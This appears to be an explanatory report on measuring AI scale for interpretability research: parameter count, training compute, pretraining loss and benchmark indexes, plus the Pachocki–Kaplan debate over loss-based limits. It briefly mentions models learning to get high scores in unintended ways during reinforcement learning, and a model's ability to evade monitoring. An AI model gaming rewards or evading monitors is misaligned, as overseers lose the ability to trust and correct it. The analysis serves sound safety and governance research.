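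That rise disappears if we measure heads as a share of the model's total. The 135 heads in the smallest model are 94% of its total, while the 50 and 93 heads in the larger two are 13% and 9% of theirs. Similarly, the repetition circuit grows from 22 heads to 28 but shrinks from 5.7% of the total to 2.7%. The count matters to a researcher who has to study each head by hand, but the share is a better measure of how localized the computation is.

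The results for Qwen2.5 need some caution because Venkatesh's text and results table disagree. In the text, Venkatesh reports that it takes eight heads to disrupt fact recall in the smallest model and describes a sudden change between 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, but the table lists one head at every size. Another experiment does suggest that something changes. Switching off every head in the first layer reduces accuracy on facts by 36% in the smallest model and by more than 90% in the other two.

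"One head" may also mean something different in the two families. In Qwen2.5, six or seven heads share each set of keys and values, so disabling a shared set disrupts all of them. This could explain the gap on the names task, where Pythia needs two to five heads, but not a gap of 50 to 1.

A more serious worry is that the crucial head is in the first layer of the two larger Qwen2.5 models, both for names and for facts. Every later layer depends on the first, so switching off a head there might impair the model's processing of any text, rather than reveal a circuit for names or facts. Venkatesh found that switching off heads in other layers did no such harm, but those heads don't affect the whole network in the same way. A better check would be to test whether the model can still predict ordinary text with the crucial head off.

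Even if the circuits are concentrated, grouped query attention may not be the reason. As Venkatesh acknowledges, the families also differ in their training data, tokenization and training methods. Two models with the same parameter count may therefore have had very different amounts of training compute. Settling whether attention is the reason would require two models that differ only in their attention. Without that comparison, *Architecture, Not Scale* gives good reason to distrust trends with size that are measured across families, but weaker reason to credit grouped query attention. Finding the head that a task depends on is also only a first step toward explaining what the head does.

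### Splitting compute into parameters and data

The clearest evidence that compute is too coarse a measure comes from *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, a paper by Guide Labs. The company trained its models to be interpretable, so the results don't describe ordinary models. It also sells the interpretable models, so it has a commercial interest in the finding that interpretability improves with scale.

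Before training, Guide Labs labelled the text with a library of more than 33,000 concepts. A module near the end of the network then splits the model's internal state into three parts: concepts from the library, further concepts that the model discovers for itself, and a remainder. The company measured four things:

- Detection error is how badly the module identifies which library concepts are present.
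- Overlap is how far the library concepts and the discovered concepts duplicate each other.
- Concept share is how much of each prediction passes through concepts rather than the remainder.
- Label match is a rating from 1 to 5 of how well the words that a concept promotes fit the concept's name.

Lower is better for detection error and overlap, and higher is better for the other two. Guide Labs first related each metric m to training compute C alone:

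m(C) = e ± A × C^(−β)

Here e is the value that the metric approaches as compute grows without limit, A sets how far from e a model starts, and β sets how quickly it gets there. The sign is plus for metrics that fall towards e and minus for those that rise. All four metrics improved with compute, but the formula explained only 49% to 75% of the variation between models (R² of 0.49 to 0.75).

Training compute doesn't show how a training run was split between model size and data. Suppose one model has 1 billion parameters and is trained on 1 trillion tokens, while another has 10 billion parameters and is trained on 100 billion tokens. By the usual rule, compute is 6 × parameters × tokens, so both runs take 6 × 10²¹ operations. Any formula that uses compute alone must therefore predict the same interpretability for both models.

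Guide Labs' second formula keeps parameters N and tokens D apart:

m(N, D) = e ± (A × N^(−α) + B × D^(−β))

The exponent α sets how quickly the metric improves with size, and β sets how quickly it improves with data. R² rose to between 0.62 and 0.94. Some of that rise was inevitable because this formula has five adjustable numbers instead of three. But Guide Labs' *Interpretability Has Scaling Laws* (2026) explains that models with equal compute also differed in a regular way. Larger models detected concepts better and had less overlap, while models trained on more text had a better label match. Concept share depended on both size and data.

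In the family that includes Steerling, the 8-billion-parameter model, the fitted exponents for label match are α = 0.022 and β = 0.346. Going from the smaller model to the larger one divides the parameter term by 10^0.022, which shrinks it by about 5%. It also multiplies the data term by 10^0.346, or about 2.2, because the larger model was trained on a tenth as much text. Both terms measure the model's shortfall from the ideal, so the larger model should have the worse label match. For overlap, α is 0.904 and β is 0.659, so the parameter term shrinks to about an eighth of its size and the data term grows 4.6-fold. Across the models Guide Labs trained, parameters mattered more for overlap, so the larger model should do better if that pattern extends to these two runs.

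Which of the two models is more interpretable therefore depends on whether we measure overlap or label match. A graph against compute hides this by putting both models at the same horizontal position.

Guide Labs then fitted both formulas to only its smaller models and used them to predict the metrics for Steerling. The company puts Steerling's training compute at 7.6 × 10²² operations, somewhat more than the rule of thumb gives.

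| Metric | Predicted from compute | Predicted from parameters and tokens | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection error | 0.002 | 0.002 | 0.002 |
| Overlap | 2.157 | 0.624 | 1.550 |
| Concept share | 0.915 | 0.844 | 0.876 |
| Label match | 3.870 | 3.967 | 3.770 |

Guide Labs describes overlap as better than predicted, which is true only of the prediction from compute. Overlap was about two and a half times what the more detailed formula predicted. The detailed formula was closer than the compute prediction only for concept share, and only slightly. It fit the small models much better but predicted the large one no better overall, which is a known risk of adding adjustable numbers to a formula. With only one large model, this is also a weak test of either formula.

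Training directly rewarded these models for detecting library concepts, rebuilding the internal state from concepts and keeping the two kinds of concept separate. Larger networks usually get better at whatever their training rewards, so the improvements with scale in detection error, overlap and concept share are roughly what one would expect. Label match, which depended mainly on data, is more informative because no part of the training rewarded it as directly.

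The concept library may also have put small models at a disadvantage, because it is the same size for every model and so takes up a larger share of a small model's parameters. The concept module is 4% of Steerling. Guide Labs says that the library makes the smallest models worse at predicting text, which exaggerates how fast prediction improves with scale. It may also exaggerate how fast the interpretability metrics improve. Still, these models show that interpretability doesn't have to decline with scale, at least if a developer trains to prevent it.

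### Why size and compute have become weaker guides

Parameter count used to be fairly clear, because a model used all its parameters on every token. Many recent models are mixtures of experts, which send each token through only some of their parameters. They differ from sparse-weight transformers, in which training sets most individual connections to zero. A comment on the post *My picture of the present in AI* estimates that GPT-4 used about one parameter in eight on each token, and that Kimi K2 uses about one in thirty.

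A mixture-of-experts model has two parameter counts, the total and the number active on each token. Suppose one has a trillion parameters and uses one in thirty, or about 33 billion, on each token. It is much larger than an ordinary 70-billion-parameter model by total count, but less than half the size by active count. Switching from one count to the other can therefore reverse a trend in interpretability. Neither count is obviously the right one. To explain a single answer, a researcher needs to follow only the active parameters, but a search for hidden abilities has to cover all of them. Training compute depends on the active count.

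Developers can also transfer ability from a large model to a small one through distillation, which means training the small model to imitate the large one. In an early example that Epoch AI describes, DistilBERT kept 97% of the larger model's performance with 40% fewer parameters and 3% of the training compute. The compute for the small model's training run doesn't include what was used to train the large model. If a developer uses one model to write training text for another, the compute used to write that text may also be missing from the total.

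Ordinary training has become much more efficient. According to *10x more training compute = 5x greater task length (kind of)*, Qwen2 72B used roughly as much compute as GPT-3.5 but can handle much longer tasks. *I believe open data pretty strongly contradicts your claims* compares families of models on HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible continuations, and finds at least a tenfold gain in compute efficiency. On a graph that covers several years, the same amount of compute therefore corresponds to very different levels of ability.

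Anthropic recently disclosed, in a statement by McCandlish, that most Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ operations each to train. Some of these models advanced the frontier of AI capability. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that McCandlish attributed much of the recent progress to better algorithms rather than more compute. According to 机器之心, Kaplan went further and said that a developer might stay at the frontier without ever exceeding 10²⁶ operations in a single training run. California and New York both use that figure to decide which models count as frontier models. Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10²⁵ since June.

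The disclosure still doesn't give a value for any particular model. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) points out that the total includes reinforcement learning, but a reply there notes that "most" allows for the largest models, Mythos and Fable, to have used more. The AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt, quoted in *Over eight months of progress in two*, speculated that Mythos took around 10²⁷. Earlier, a note on Willison's blog (2025) reported Anthropic as saying that Claude 3.7 Sonnet didn't count as a 10²⁶ model. A graph of interpretability against compute for commercial models would therefore rely on estimates that could easily be several times too high or too low.

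Reinforcement learning further weakens both measures, because it can add a lot of ability with little compute and no extra parameters. Epoch AI compares GPT-4o with o1, which OpenAI probably made by training GPT-4o further in reasoning. Scores rose from 48% to 77% on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, and from 50% to 95% on a set of difficult mathematics problems. The extra training probably took less than a tenth of the compute used to pretrain GPT-4o. If both guesses are right, the two models are the same size and nearly equal in training compute, so they would have almost the same horizontal position on a graph of ability against either measure. Epoch AI estimates that using the extra compute for more pretraining would have changed the scores very little.

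Compute keeps some practical advantages, which Epoch AI also describes. Auditors can check it after training, and it means much the same thing at every company. It is still useful for picking out the models that deserve a closer look, even if it is a poor way to rank them.

The same trained model can also do better if it has more time to think or has tools such as web search, but its parameter count and training compute stay the same. That is appropriate for a study of neurons or circuits, because the researcher is still examining the same network with the same parameters. But extra thinking time can change what the model writes down and what it works out silently, so these two measures may leave out what matters for a study of written reasoning.

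## Is pretraining loss a better measure?

Pretraining loss is in several ways a better measure than parameter count or training compute, because it reflects what a model learned rather than the resources used to train it. But it doesn't rank finished models reliably, because the loss usually reported depends on how a model splits text into tokens and leaves out everything that happens after pretraining. Both problems came up in late 2026, when OpenAI and Anthropic publicly disagreed over whether the industry should use loss to set limits on AI development.

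### Loss per token and loss per byte

For a text of T tokens, the loss is

L = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_T) / T

where p₁ is the probability that the model gave to the first token, p₂ is the probability it gave to the second after seeing the first, and so on. Perplexity is e^L. A model that predicted every token with certainty would have a loss of 0 and a perplexity of 1.

The formula divides by T, so the result depends on the tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens. Suppose three models predict the word "unbelievable", which takes up 12 bytes because computers usually store each English letter as one byte.

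| Model | Tokens | Probability of each token | Probability of the word | Loss per token | Loss per byte |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | un, believable | 1/8 | 1/64 | 2.08 | 0.35 |
| B | un, believ, able | 1/4 | 1/64 | 1.39 | 0.35 |
| C | un, believ, able | 1/5 | 1/125 | 1.61 | 0.40 |

Models A and B predict the word equally well, but B's loss per token is a third lower because its tokenizer splits the word into three pieces instead of two. Model C gives the word about half the probability that A does, yet its loss per token is also lower than A's. Loss per byte ranks the three correctly because the word has 12 bytes with any tokenizer. It equals the loss per token times the number of tokens, divided by the number of bytes.

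This is why Anthropic's models look better than OpenAI's on loss per token, as Davidmanheim pointed out. The same problem can distort a single company's figures. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) raises the concern that OpenAI's published series may not correct for the new tokenizer introduced with GPT-4o. The new tokenizer has about twice as many tokens to choose from, so it tends to cut text into fewer, longer pieces. Without a correction, GPT-4o would look like a worse predictor, relative to GPT-4, than it is.

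Even loss per byte is only comparable if the models predict the same text. OpenAI and Anthropic each use their own private code as test text. According to oaoage, Kaplan thinks outsiders can therefore compare the slopes of the two companies' curves but not the levels. Comparing slopes is risky too, because the same improvement can lower loss by different amounts on easy text and hard text. A shared test would solve this. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think a reasonable third party could put one together fairly easily.

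### One number for size, data and efficiency

A developer can lower a model's loss by making it larger, training it on more text or finding a better training method. Loss reflects all three, so it avoids several of the problems with size and compute. A mixture-of-experts model has a single loss, so researchers don't have to choose between its total and active parameter counts. If a small model learned by imitating a large one, its loss reflects the ability it gained that way. If a new algorithm makes training ten times as efficient, models trained with it reach a lower loss with the same compute.

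*Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du, Zeng, Dong and Tang, 2024) gave early evidence that pretraining loss tracks ability, however a model reached that loss. The paper compared models of different sizes, trained on different amounts of text, that shared the same data source, tokenizer and architecture. Models with equal loss did about equally well on a range of tasks. On some tasks, scores stayed at chance until the loss fell below a certain value, then started to rise.

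Olah's explanation of the curve suggests that interpretability depends on which concepts a model has learned. If so, loss is a natural choice for the horizontal axis, because two models with the same loss would probably have learned similar concepts, even if one was much larger. But Du and colleagues held fixed most of the things that differ between companies, and their study came before developers began to improve models mainly through reinforcement learning.

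Pachocki makes a broader argument from compression. A model that predicts text well can also compress it, because storing a text takes about −log₂ p bits, where p is the probability the model gives it. Models A and B above could store "unbelievable" in 6 bits. In Pachocki's view, the intelligence of modern AI comes from training a predictor on a very large body of text, and the other methods developers use mostly put that intelligence to use.

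But you can't tell from a model's loss which abilities it has. According to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026), OpenAI's loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and had fallen to about 0.76 when its models began to solve open mathematical problems. That is a drop in perplexity from 2.7 to 2.1. The AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky commented that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss.

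It is also hard to know how much a given improvement in loss means. Loss can't reach zero on real text, since no predictor could know exactly what a person will write next, and nobody knows how low it can go. If the lowest achievable loss on OpenAI's test were 0.60, going from 0.76 to 0.68 would remove half of the avoidable loss. If the minimum were 0.30, the same step would remove only about a sixth.

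A lower loss also doesn't always mean more correct answers. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) shows mathematically that perplexity can favour a confident model over a more accurate one. For example, suppose two models answer two-option questions. The first always gives the right option a probability of 0.6, so its preferred answer is right every time, and its loss is 0.51. The second gives the right option 0.99 on nine questions out of ten and 0.01 on the tenth. It is right only 90% of the time, but its loss is lower, at 0.47.

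### Circuit size plotted against loss

Researchers at OpenAI have used loss as the horizontal axis in a study of interpretability. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, trained small language models to have simpler circuits, then plotted the size of the circuits against pretraining loss. (Leo Gao also led the earlier study of autoencoders on GPT-4.)

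Most transformers are dense. Nearly all of their weights (the strengths of the connections) are nonzero, so each neuron has many connections. Gao and colleagues made most of the weights zero by keeping only the largest ones in each part of the network after each training step. They began with all the weights and tightened the limit gradually, usually over the first half of training. In the sparsest models, only about 1 weight in 1,000 remained. A neuron with so few connections can't easily share a concept with many other neurons, which favors keeping concepts separate.

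The models learned from Python code, and the researchers wrote 20 simple coding tasks to test them. Each task is a choice between two possible next tokens. In one, the model has to close quoted text with the same kind of quotation mark, single or double, that opened it.

For each of the 20 tasks, the researchers searched automatically for the smallest part of the network, or circuit, that could reach a loss of 0.15. That loss corresponds to giving the right answer a probability of about 86%. They froze each component outside the circuit at its average activity, so that it carried no information about the text. They then counted the connections in each circuit and took the geometric mean over the tasks. A smaller number means a more interpretable model by this measure.

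The circuit for quotation marks in one model has just 12 components and 9 connections. One neuron detects quotation marks, and another distinguishes single from double. A later attention head uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's signal to the position where the model predicts the closing mark.

Circuits in the sparse models were about 16 times smaller than those in dense models with comparable pretraining loss. Matching on loss mattered because sparse training makes a model worse at predicting text, and a weaker model might have smaller circuits for that reason alone.

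Gao and colleagues also changed the models in three ways that lower the loss, and the effect on the circuits depended on the change.

| Change | Pretraining loss | Circuits |
|---|---|---|
| Allow more nonzero weights in a model of the same total size | Improves | Get larger |
| Make the model larger with the same number of nonzero weights | Improves | Get smaller |
| Train on more text | Improves | Usually get larger |

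The first row shows a trade-off between capability and interpretability. The second shows that a larger model can improve that trade-off, with both better loss and better circuits. For the same number of connections, a larger network has more possible places to put them and fewer connections per neuron.

Interpretability is hard to predict from loss, because two developers could reach the same loss, one by widening the network and the other by training for longer, and end up with circuits of different sizes. Loss combines size, data and efficiency into one number, which is convenient for measuring capability but hides differences that matter for interpretability. Compute had the same problem in Guide Labs' models, because size and data affected different interpretability metrics.

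The tasks also stayed the same as the models grew, so the second row shows that a larger model can do the same 20 easy tasks with smaller circuits. It doesn't show that circuits for the larger model's new abilities are small. Gao and colleagues expect circuits for complex behaviour in more capable models to be extremely large, even on optimistic assumptions.

Gao and colleagues found it hard to keep sparse models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. Sparse models also need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute to train and run as dense models of similar capability. Gao and colleagues think sparse models are unlikely ever to match the most capable models. They suggest building a series of sparse models up to about the level of GPT-3, in the hope that large dense models contain similar circuits.

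People can't necessarily understand a circuit just because it is small, so the researchers also studied three by hand, spending about a day on each. They chose circuits that looked simple, which limits how far the results generalize. One circuit determines whether the model closes a list with one bracket or two by averaging a signal for open brackets over all the preceding text. The researchers therefore predicted that a very long list would dilute the signal and make the model close a nested list incorrectly. It did, and so did dense models of similar capability. A correct prediction about a new situation is stronger evidence of understanding than a low number of connections.

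*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) applies a stricter standard, whether people can explain a single weight. It covers a sparse model from Gao and colleagues' study, a sparse and a dense model trained on simple stories, and a small dense Pythia model. A substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in the sparse models met this standard, a far larger fraction than in the dense ones. The zeros need no explanation, so people can account for a large share of a sparse model's weights one at a time. Like the 16-fold difference in circuit size, this result suggests that how developers train a model can greatly affect its interpretability in ways that aren't reflected in its loss.

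### Pachocki's proposal for shared limits

On 22 November 2026, Pachocki published the losses of 13 models that OpenAI had trained since GPT-3.5, measured on company code kept out of training. Pachocki proposed that AI developers agree on "common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements". They would commit not to pass a limit until people's ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a concrete milestone, such as a replacement for the monitors that read a model's chain of thought.

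Under the proposal, developers could increase capability only after improving interpretability. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70, and expects the main current methods of checking a model's alignment to get worse as models approach that range.

Loss has a clear advantage over compute as a measure of capability. If AI systems discover more efficient ways to train their successors, a limit on compute will allow increasingly capable models, while a limit on loss will still restrict how good the pretrained model can be.

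But OpenAI's own figures also show that loss can miss much of the progress between models. Don't Worry About the Vase notes that the loss changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later. OpenAI's progress over that time came almost entirely from post-training and the move to reasoning models. On a graph against loss, those models would line up almost vertically, like the Claude Sonnet models. OpenAI acknowledges that it had only a small amount of test text, so the models' order by loss could partly be noise.

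### Kaplan's objections

Kaplan replied on 4 December with Anthropic's own loss curve. Kaplan called loss "an excellent research tool", useful for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining, but had three objections to basing a limit on it.

First, pretraining loss doesn't reflect the effects of reinforcement learning. Kaplan's example is the three Claude Sonnet models, which have nearly equal losses but index scores of 130, 133 and 140. If developers had agreed on a limit set at Claude 3.5 Sonnet's loss, Claude 3.7 Sonnet could have met it with almost no change to its pretraining.

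This objection applies to interpretability graphs as well as to limits. Pretraining loss describes the base model, before post-training, but people use the finished model. Reinforcement learning changes the network's weights, so it could change the circuits and features without changing the recorded loss. This isn't a problem for studies of base models, like the one on weight-sparse transformers. But if a graph plotted the Claude models that people talk to by pretraining loss, each point's horizontal position would describe the base model rather than the network the researchers examined.

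Kaplan's second objection is that, under a limit, developers could game the number through choices about training and test format. Larsen and colleagues give the example of a very capable model that never writes the letter Z. The model would assign a probability of zero to any Z in the test text, and its loss would be infinite because −ln 0 is infinite.

Anyone checking the model would notice that trick. Larsen and colleagues worry more about cases where it isn't clear whether a developer is cheating. A company might switch to a model that predicts several tokens at once, or adopt an unusual tokenizer, for reasons unrelated to the limit. They suggest that auditors read the training code and data, and perhaps train the model a little further to bring out any hidden ability. Davidmanheim thinks loss is still harder to manipulate than most alternatives, unless a developer deliberately sabotages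 it. This objection matters much less when researchers plot interpretability against loss and nobody has set a limit on it, because developers then have no reason to make their models look weak.

The third objection is that limiting pretraining would push companies to do more reinforcement learning, which "may be a more dangerous path" (Kaplan's post, quoted in The Rupture Brief). During reinforcement learning, a model can learn to get high scores in ways its developers didn't intend. Lorica adds, from Anthropic's reply, that companies could use the time under a limit to find better training methods. Larsen and colleagues similarly worry that companies would build up methods they weren't yet using. Someone could steal these methods, or a company that broke the agreement could use them to catch up very quickly.

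Kaplan would use several measures. According to oaoage, they include a model's overall capability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. Using several makes sense for a limit because they are harder to manipulate than one. It would be awkward for a graph of interpretability, because a model's ability to evade monitoring depends partly on how well people can monitor it.

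### How much progress does loss miss?

The three Sonnet models show that capability can improve without a change in loss, but not how often it does. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, tried to measure this with open-weight models, whose developers publish the parameters so that anyone can run them. The sample was 19 reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026, with between 8 billion and 1 trillion parameters. Ivanov measured each base model's loss in a way that doesn't depend on the tokenizer, and took the finished model's score from Epoch AI's capability index. Ivanov then fitted the formula

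index score = a + b × loss + c × release date

Here c is the number of index points that models gain each year if their loss stays the same. The estimate was 6.9 points (95% interval 4.8 to 9.0). The best open-weight reasoning models improved by 13.3 points a year over the same period, so models at a fixed loss improved about 52% as fast (interval 35% to 75%). The formula accounted for 90% of the variation in index scores.

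By this estimate, two open models with the same loss but released 18 months apart would typically differ by about 10 index points, and a graph against loss would not show that difference.

Ivanov's method also addresses a criticism of OpenAI's data. The philosopher Toby Ord had suggested that measuring loss on code could be misleading because recent models learn from more code. Ivanov measured loss on web text, code and a mixture of other material, all written after the models' training data ended, and got about the same answer each time. This suggests that the choice of test text matters little, at least for open models. But the 52% is a rough figure because it is based on only 19 models, and using only one company's models can change it considerably. Release date is also a proxy for everything that improved over those 18 months, so the estimate can't separate the effect of reinforcement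 learning from that of other changes, such as better use of thinking time.

METR's Megan Kinniment, Manish Shetty and Brian Goodrich suggest that models differ in how well they use additional output tokens, for example in a long chain of reasoning. The Swedish technology site Techkoll describes the idea in *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). A model that uses a long answer better can score higher on benchmarks even if its base model predicts text no better. Such differences might explain why OpenAI's loss started to fall much faster in 2026 while capability indexes stayed on trend. METR presents this as a hypothesis, in a note that it reviewed less thoroughly than its full reports.

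If the hypothesis is right, loss mostly reflects what the network can do on each token, while an index also reflects how well the model combines work across many tokens. Loss would then be the more natural measure for studying neurons and circuits in base models, but a poor one for studying what finished models write.

Both sides of the dispute can cite Ivanov's estimate. If about half of progress depends on better pretraining, a limit on loss could slow AI development substantially. Larsen and colleagues, who favour stronger measures, still support the proposal for roughly this reason. They accept that it is incomplete, but think developers could start with loss and add other restrictions later. Pachocki's wording allows this, since the limits would also be based on "other measurements".

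Kaplan's best reply is that the 52% comes from a period when nobody limited loss. Companies divided their effort between pretraining and post-training as they saw fit. Under a limit, they would probably move people and compute into post-training, so models at a fixed loss would improve faster than before. Ivanov acknowledges this and describes halving the rate of progress as the most a limit could achieve. Larsen and colleagues think it plausible that post-training alone could turn today's pretrained models into an AI researcher better than any human.

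This reply is also a reason for caution about the milestone in Pachocki's proposal. If developers reach the limit, stop improving their base models and turn to reinforcement learning, the finished models could become harder to understand and monitor while their loss stays at the limit. To keep oversight ahead of capability, developers would have to test it on each new finished model, even if the model's loss hasn't changed.

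## Can benchmark scores be combined into one scale?

Researchers can combine benchmark scores into one scale, and one number per model predicts most of the scores fairly well. Benchmarks test the finished model, so the scale also reflects the effects of reinforcement learning. Pretraining loss leaves these out, as Kaplan objected. But a single number hides differences in what models are good at. It also raises a problem for interpretability studies that use tests the model itself takes, because a more capable model may do better on them just as it does on other tests.

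### Why one benchmark isn't enough

A benchmark can only distinguish between models over a limited range of ability. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain et al., 2025) points out that the original GPT and GPT-2 would both score 0% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, although GPT-2 was much more capable. At the other extreme, o1 and o3 would probably both score almost perfectly on WinoGrande, an older test of common sense. The useful range of scores can also be narrower than 0% to 100%, because guessing earns 25% on four-option questions and mistakes in the answer key can keep even a perfect model below full marks.

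Benchmarks also tend to saturate within one to three years, according to Epoch AI. In December 2025, Ho and colleagues estimated that the hardest benchmarks, including Tier 4 of FrontierMath, were still well beyond the best models. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports that the model scored 98% on Tier 4, 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 and 100% on ExploitBench. On a graph of interpretability against Tier 4 scores, most models from 2025 would sit near the left edge and Astra at the right edge, with little in between.

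Test questions can also leak into training data, which researchers call contamination. A model that has memorized the answers scores higher without being more capable. *Section 6*, an online summary of Anthropic's capability tests for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the company left out the MMMU-Pro benchmark because it couldn't resolve concerns about contamination. On the programming benchmark SWE-bench, Anthropic removed problems that the model might have memorized, and the model's gains remained however strict the filter was. So contamination doesn't always explain a high score, but outsiders can rarely check this because they don't know what data a commercial model was trained on.

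### Item response theory

Exam designers have a method for comparing people who answered different questions. Item response theory places people's ability and the questions' difficulty on the same scale, and the chance of a correct answer depends on the difference between them:

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

Here C is ability, D is difficulty and a is the slope, which sets how quickly the chance of success rises with ability. When C equals D, the chance is 50%. The formula gives a logistic curve, which is steep in the middle and nearly flat close to 0% and 100%.

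Ho and colleagues applied this formula to whole benchmarks because question-by-question results are often unavailable. In their version, P is a model's average score on a benchmark, and the slope reflects how much the tasks vary in difficulty. The table uses their estimates of C for four models. WinoGrande has D = 0 and a = 1 because they chose it as the reference point. The other two benchmarks are invented. Both have a = 4, and their difficulties are 2.2 and 4.

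| Model | Estimated ability | WinoGrande | Medium benchmark | Hard benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 1.60 | 83% | 8% | below 1% |
| GPT-4o | 1.77 | 85% | 15% | below 1% |
| o3 | 2.51 | 92% | 78% | below 1% |
| GPT-5 | 2.65 | 93% | 86% | below 1% |

For GPT-5 on the medium benchmark, a(C − D) is 4 × (2.65 − 2.2) = 1.8, and 1 / (1 + e^(−1.8)) is 0.86. The four models' scores differ clearly on the medium benchmark but barely on the hard one.

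Researchers have to estimate abilities from scores, and the same error in a score changes the estimate much more on the flat parts of the curve. If GPT-5 scored 88% on the medium benchmark instead of 86%, its estimated ability would rise by about 0.04. If it scored 95% on WinoGrande instead of 93%, the estimate would rise by about 0.36, which is the gap between o3-mini and GPT-5. Scores near a benchmark's floor or ceiling are therefore weak evidence of which model is better.

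Ho and colleagues estimated all the abilities, difficulties and slopes together by finding the values that best reproduced 1,324 known scores. The data covered 179 models and 38 benchmarks, so about four-fifths of the possible scores were missing. The method can handle these gaps if there is enough overlap in which benchmarks the models took. For example, if models A and B both took an easy benchmark, and B and C both took a hard one, B's results make it possible to compare A with C.

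Only the differences between abilities and difficulties matter, so researchers can choose the units and the zero point. Epoch AI uses this method for its public index and sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Epoch AI says that, in theory, a 10-point rise is equally impressive anywhere on the scale. In terms of the formula, the odds of success, P / (1 − P), equal e^(a(C − D)), so a fixed gain in C multiplies the odds on a given benchmark by the same factor wherever the model started. On the medium benchmark, the step from o3 to GPT-5 multiplies the odds by about 1.75.

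That property comes from the logistic curve, which Ho and colleagues chose for its simplicity. Another S-shaped curve could rank the models the same way but space them differently. So Lewis's doubt about distances between models also applies here.

The index also gives a rough idea of how much progress a graph against training compute would miss. Ho and colleagues estimated that ability at a fixed amount of compute rises by about 0.3 units a year, which is more than half the 0.55 units a year for the best models overall. The estimate is very uncertain, ranging from 0.1 to 0.5, and relies on only three families of Llama models to measure the effect of compute.

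### Using an index in practice

Epoch AI requires at least four benchmark results to score a model. It fits all the models together, so new results for one model can slightly change the scores of others. A graph of interpretability against the index can therefore shift even if none of the models in it have been retested. *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026) describes a newer version of the index with better-justified uncertainty estimates, which matter most when two models have similar scores.

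Developers can also train models to do well on particular benchmarks, which makes the models look more capable than they are. Epoch AI sees some evidence that developers of open-weight models do this more aggressively. This affects interpretability research because outside researchers can usually examine only open-weight models. A graph that also includes commercial models may place the open-weight ones too far along the capability axis.

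Anthropic's internal index, described in the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, adapts Epoch AI's method to about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them private. Few models and benchmarks link Anthropic's private results to the public ones, so scores on the two indexes aren't directly comparable. Anthropic also scores different configurations of the same model separately, for example with and without a chain of thought, which makes the index more useful than parameter count or training compute for studying written reasoning.

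Combining benchmarks doesn't remove the problem of saturation. Most of Anthropic's benchmarks were too easy for Mythos Preview, which made its score uncertain. Anthropic says a different reasonable choice of benchmarks could have made the model look stronger or weaker. Its estimate of how much its progress had sped up ranged from 1.86 to 4.3 times, depending on where it split the trend in two. A claim that interpretability is falling faster per index point would be at least as sensitive to such choices.

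The ranking of the leading models can depend on the subject tested. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives Astra a general score of 166 and Claude Fable 5.1 a score of 164. On software engineering alone, Fable leads 167 to 164. Whether the more capable model is also the easier to interpret therefore depends on which index is used.

### Principal components

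The other common way to combine benchmarks is principal component analysis. It starts from a table with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark. Researchers usually rescale every column to have the same average and spread, then find the weighted sum of the columns that varies most from model to model. This sum is the first principal component. The second is the weighted sum that varies most among those uncorrelated with the first.

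Suppose there are just two benchmarks, coding and mathematics, and models that do well on one tend to do well on the other. If x and y are the rescaled scores, the components are

(x + y) / √2 and (x − y) / √2

A model that is two standard deviations above average at coding and one above average at mathematics scores 2.1 on the first component and 0.7 on the second. A model with the coding and mathematics results swapped scores 2.1 and −0.7, so a scale based only on the first component would put the two models at the same point.

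*Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, 2024) showed early on that performance across about 100 public models depended on a small number of underlying capabilities. Model families differed only in how efficiently they turned training compute into those capabilities, which helps explain why compute is a poor measure for comparing families. Scores on simple benchmarks were enough to predict how well models such as GPT-4 would do as agents.

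How much one dimension explains depends on how closely the benchmarks correlate. If every pair of p benchmarks has correlation r, the first component accounts for this share of the variation:

(1 + (p − 1)r) / p

*Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) used 12 benchmarks with an average correlation of 0.675 across 26 chat models. The formula gives a share of 70%, and the measured share was 70.8%. For models without chat training, it was 78.3%. More recently, Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73 across 17 benchmarks. The correlation was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 for those in different categories, so a model's results in one field are a good guide to its results in another.

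Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* (2025) found a lower share, about half, using only benchmarks from 2023 onwards. The difference is possibly because Ren and colleagues' models ranged from one with half a billion parameters to some of the best open models of the time, and almost all scores rise together across such a wide range. In Epoch AI's analysis, every benchmark had a positive weight in the first component, and the largest weights were similar, so it makes sense to call that component general capability.

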